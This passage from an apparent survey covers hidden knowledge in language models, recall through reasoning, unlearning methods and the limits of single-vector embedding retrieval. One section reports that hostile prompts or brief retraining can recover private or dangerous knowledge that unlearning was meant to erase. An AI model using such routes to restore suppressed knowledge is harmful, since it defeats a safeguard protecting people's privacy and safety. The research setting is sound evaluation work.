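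The probe might instead be detecting clues in the wording of the answers. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that, in the usual set-up with generated answers, a simple classifier using ten features of the visible text matches or beats probes. The paper's test removes such clues by asking for an ant's final position after a series of moves on a grid. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the model's output preferences (chance is 0.5). On paths too long for the model to follow, their scores differed little. So some hidden knowledge does seem to exist, but the 40% figure may be too high.

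Larger models also seem to store facts that they cannot always recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) estimates that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 have stored 95–98% of the facts in its benchmark, and that many of their wrong answers come from failures of recall. Letting the models reason first recovered a substantial share of the answers they had missed.

It is surprising that reasoning helps a model answer a question that needs only one fact, because such a question has no steps to work through. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, suggest that the model partly retrieves the answer through what it writes. In terms of associative memory, the related facts it writes act as extra keys. But invented facts in the reasoning made a wrong final answer more likely. Reasoning also can't retrieve a fact that isn't stored, which probably explains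 why it didn't help with the most obscure questions in Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*.

### Unlearning that hides facts

Developers sometimes use unlearning methods, which change a model's weights, to stop it from revealing knowledge such as private or dangerous information. Many of these methods seem to hide the knowledge without removing it. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, note that hostile prompts or further training can often recover knowledge that prominent methods were supposed to erase. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), current methods fail after a few steps of training designed to undo them.

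If a few steps of retraining restore a large body of knowledge that a model was made to unlearn, much of that knowledge was probably still in the weights, because so few steps would rarely be enough to store it from scratch. The best test is whether the model also recovers facts that the retraining didn't include. Such recovery would be unsurprising if unlearning mainly keeps a question from triggering its stored answer, much as an edit can override an old fact without erasing it. Suslik and colleagues suspect that unlearning methods fail partly because they overlook the table of token vectors.

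### The limits of searching with one vector

Many systems store knowledge in a collection of documents outside the model. An embedding model turns each document and each query into a single vector, and the system returns the documents whose vectors have the largest inner products with the query's. Some combinations of documents can be impossible to retrieve together, even when every document is in the collection.

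If five documents are stored in two dimensions, at the corners of a regular pentagon, a search for the best two always returns neighbours, whichever way the query points. There are ten possible pairs, but no query can return the five that aren't neighbours.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a general limit. Suppose that all vectors have length 1, that a system must be able to return every possible set of $k$ documents out of $n$, and that every document in the set must score at least $2\gamma$ higher than every document outside it. Take two different sets, with document $i$ only in the first and document $j$ only in the second. The first query must favour $i$ over $j$ by $2\gamma$, and the second must favour $j$ over $i$ by the same amount. If $u$ and $u'$ are the queries and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the documents, then

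$$(u - u') \cdot (v_i - v_j) \ge 4\gamma .$$

Two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so $u$ and $u'$ must be at least $2\gamma$ apart. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around the queries therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius $1 + \gamma$. Volume in $d$ dimensions grows as the radius to the power $d$, which limits the number of queries, and so the number of sets:

$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d .$$

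For a million documents and $\gamma = 0.1$, returning every possible set of 10 documents takes at least 52 dimensions, and every set of 1,000 takes at least 3,296. The real requirement can be much higher than these minimums. For pairs from 100 documents, the formula gives a minimum of 4 dimensions, but Weller and colleagues needed more than 18 when they adjusted the vectors directly to solve the task. However, users would never ask for most of the possible sets.

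Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT to test real embedding models. It contains 50,000 short profiles, each listing things a person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes apples?", each with exactly two correct profiles. All the correct profiles come from the same 46 people, who form 1,035 pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair. The embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct profiles among their first 100 results. Even when the models searched only those 46 profiles, the best one found fewer than 60% of the correct ones in its first two results.

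The proven limit can't explain that second result, because directly optimised vectors solved the 46-profile task in 12 dimensions and the tested models had 1,024 to 4,096. Unfamiliar text doesn't explain it either, since training on similar examples barely helped. The models seem to use their dimensions in a way that suits ordinary searches but not arbitrary combinations.

Other methods don't rely on one dense vector. BM25, a standard keyword search, came close to a perfect score on LIMIT, but its score on the small version fell by almost 90% when the researchers replaced the liked items with synonyms. Models that keep several vectors per document did much better than those with one, though they didn't solve the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when its prompt contained the queries and all 46 profiles. A language model keeps a separate vector for every token, so its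 attention can compare a query with each item in a profile instead of with a single summary of the person.
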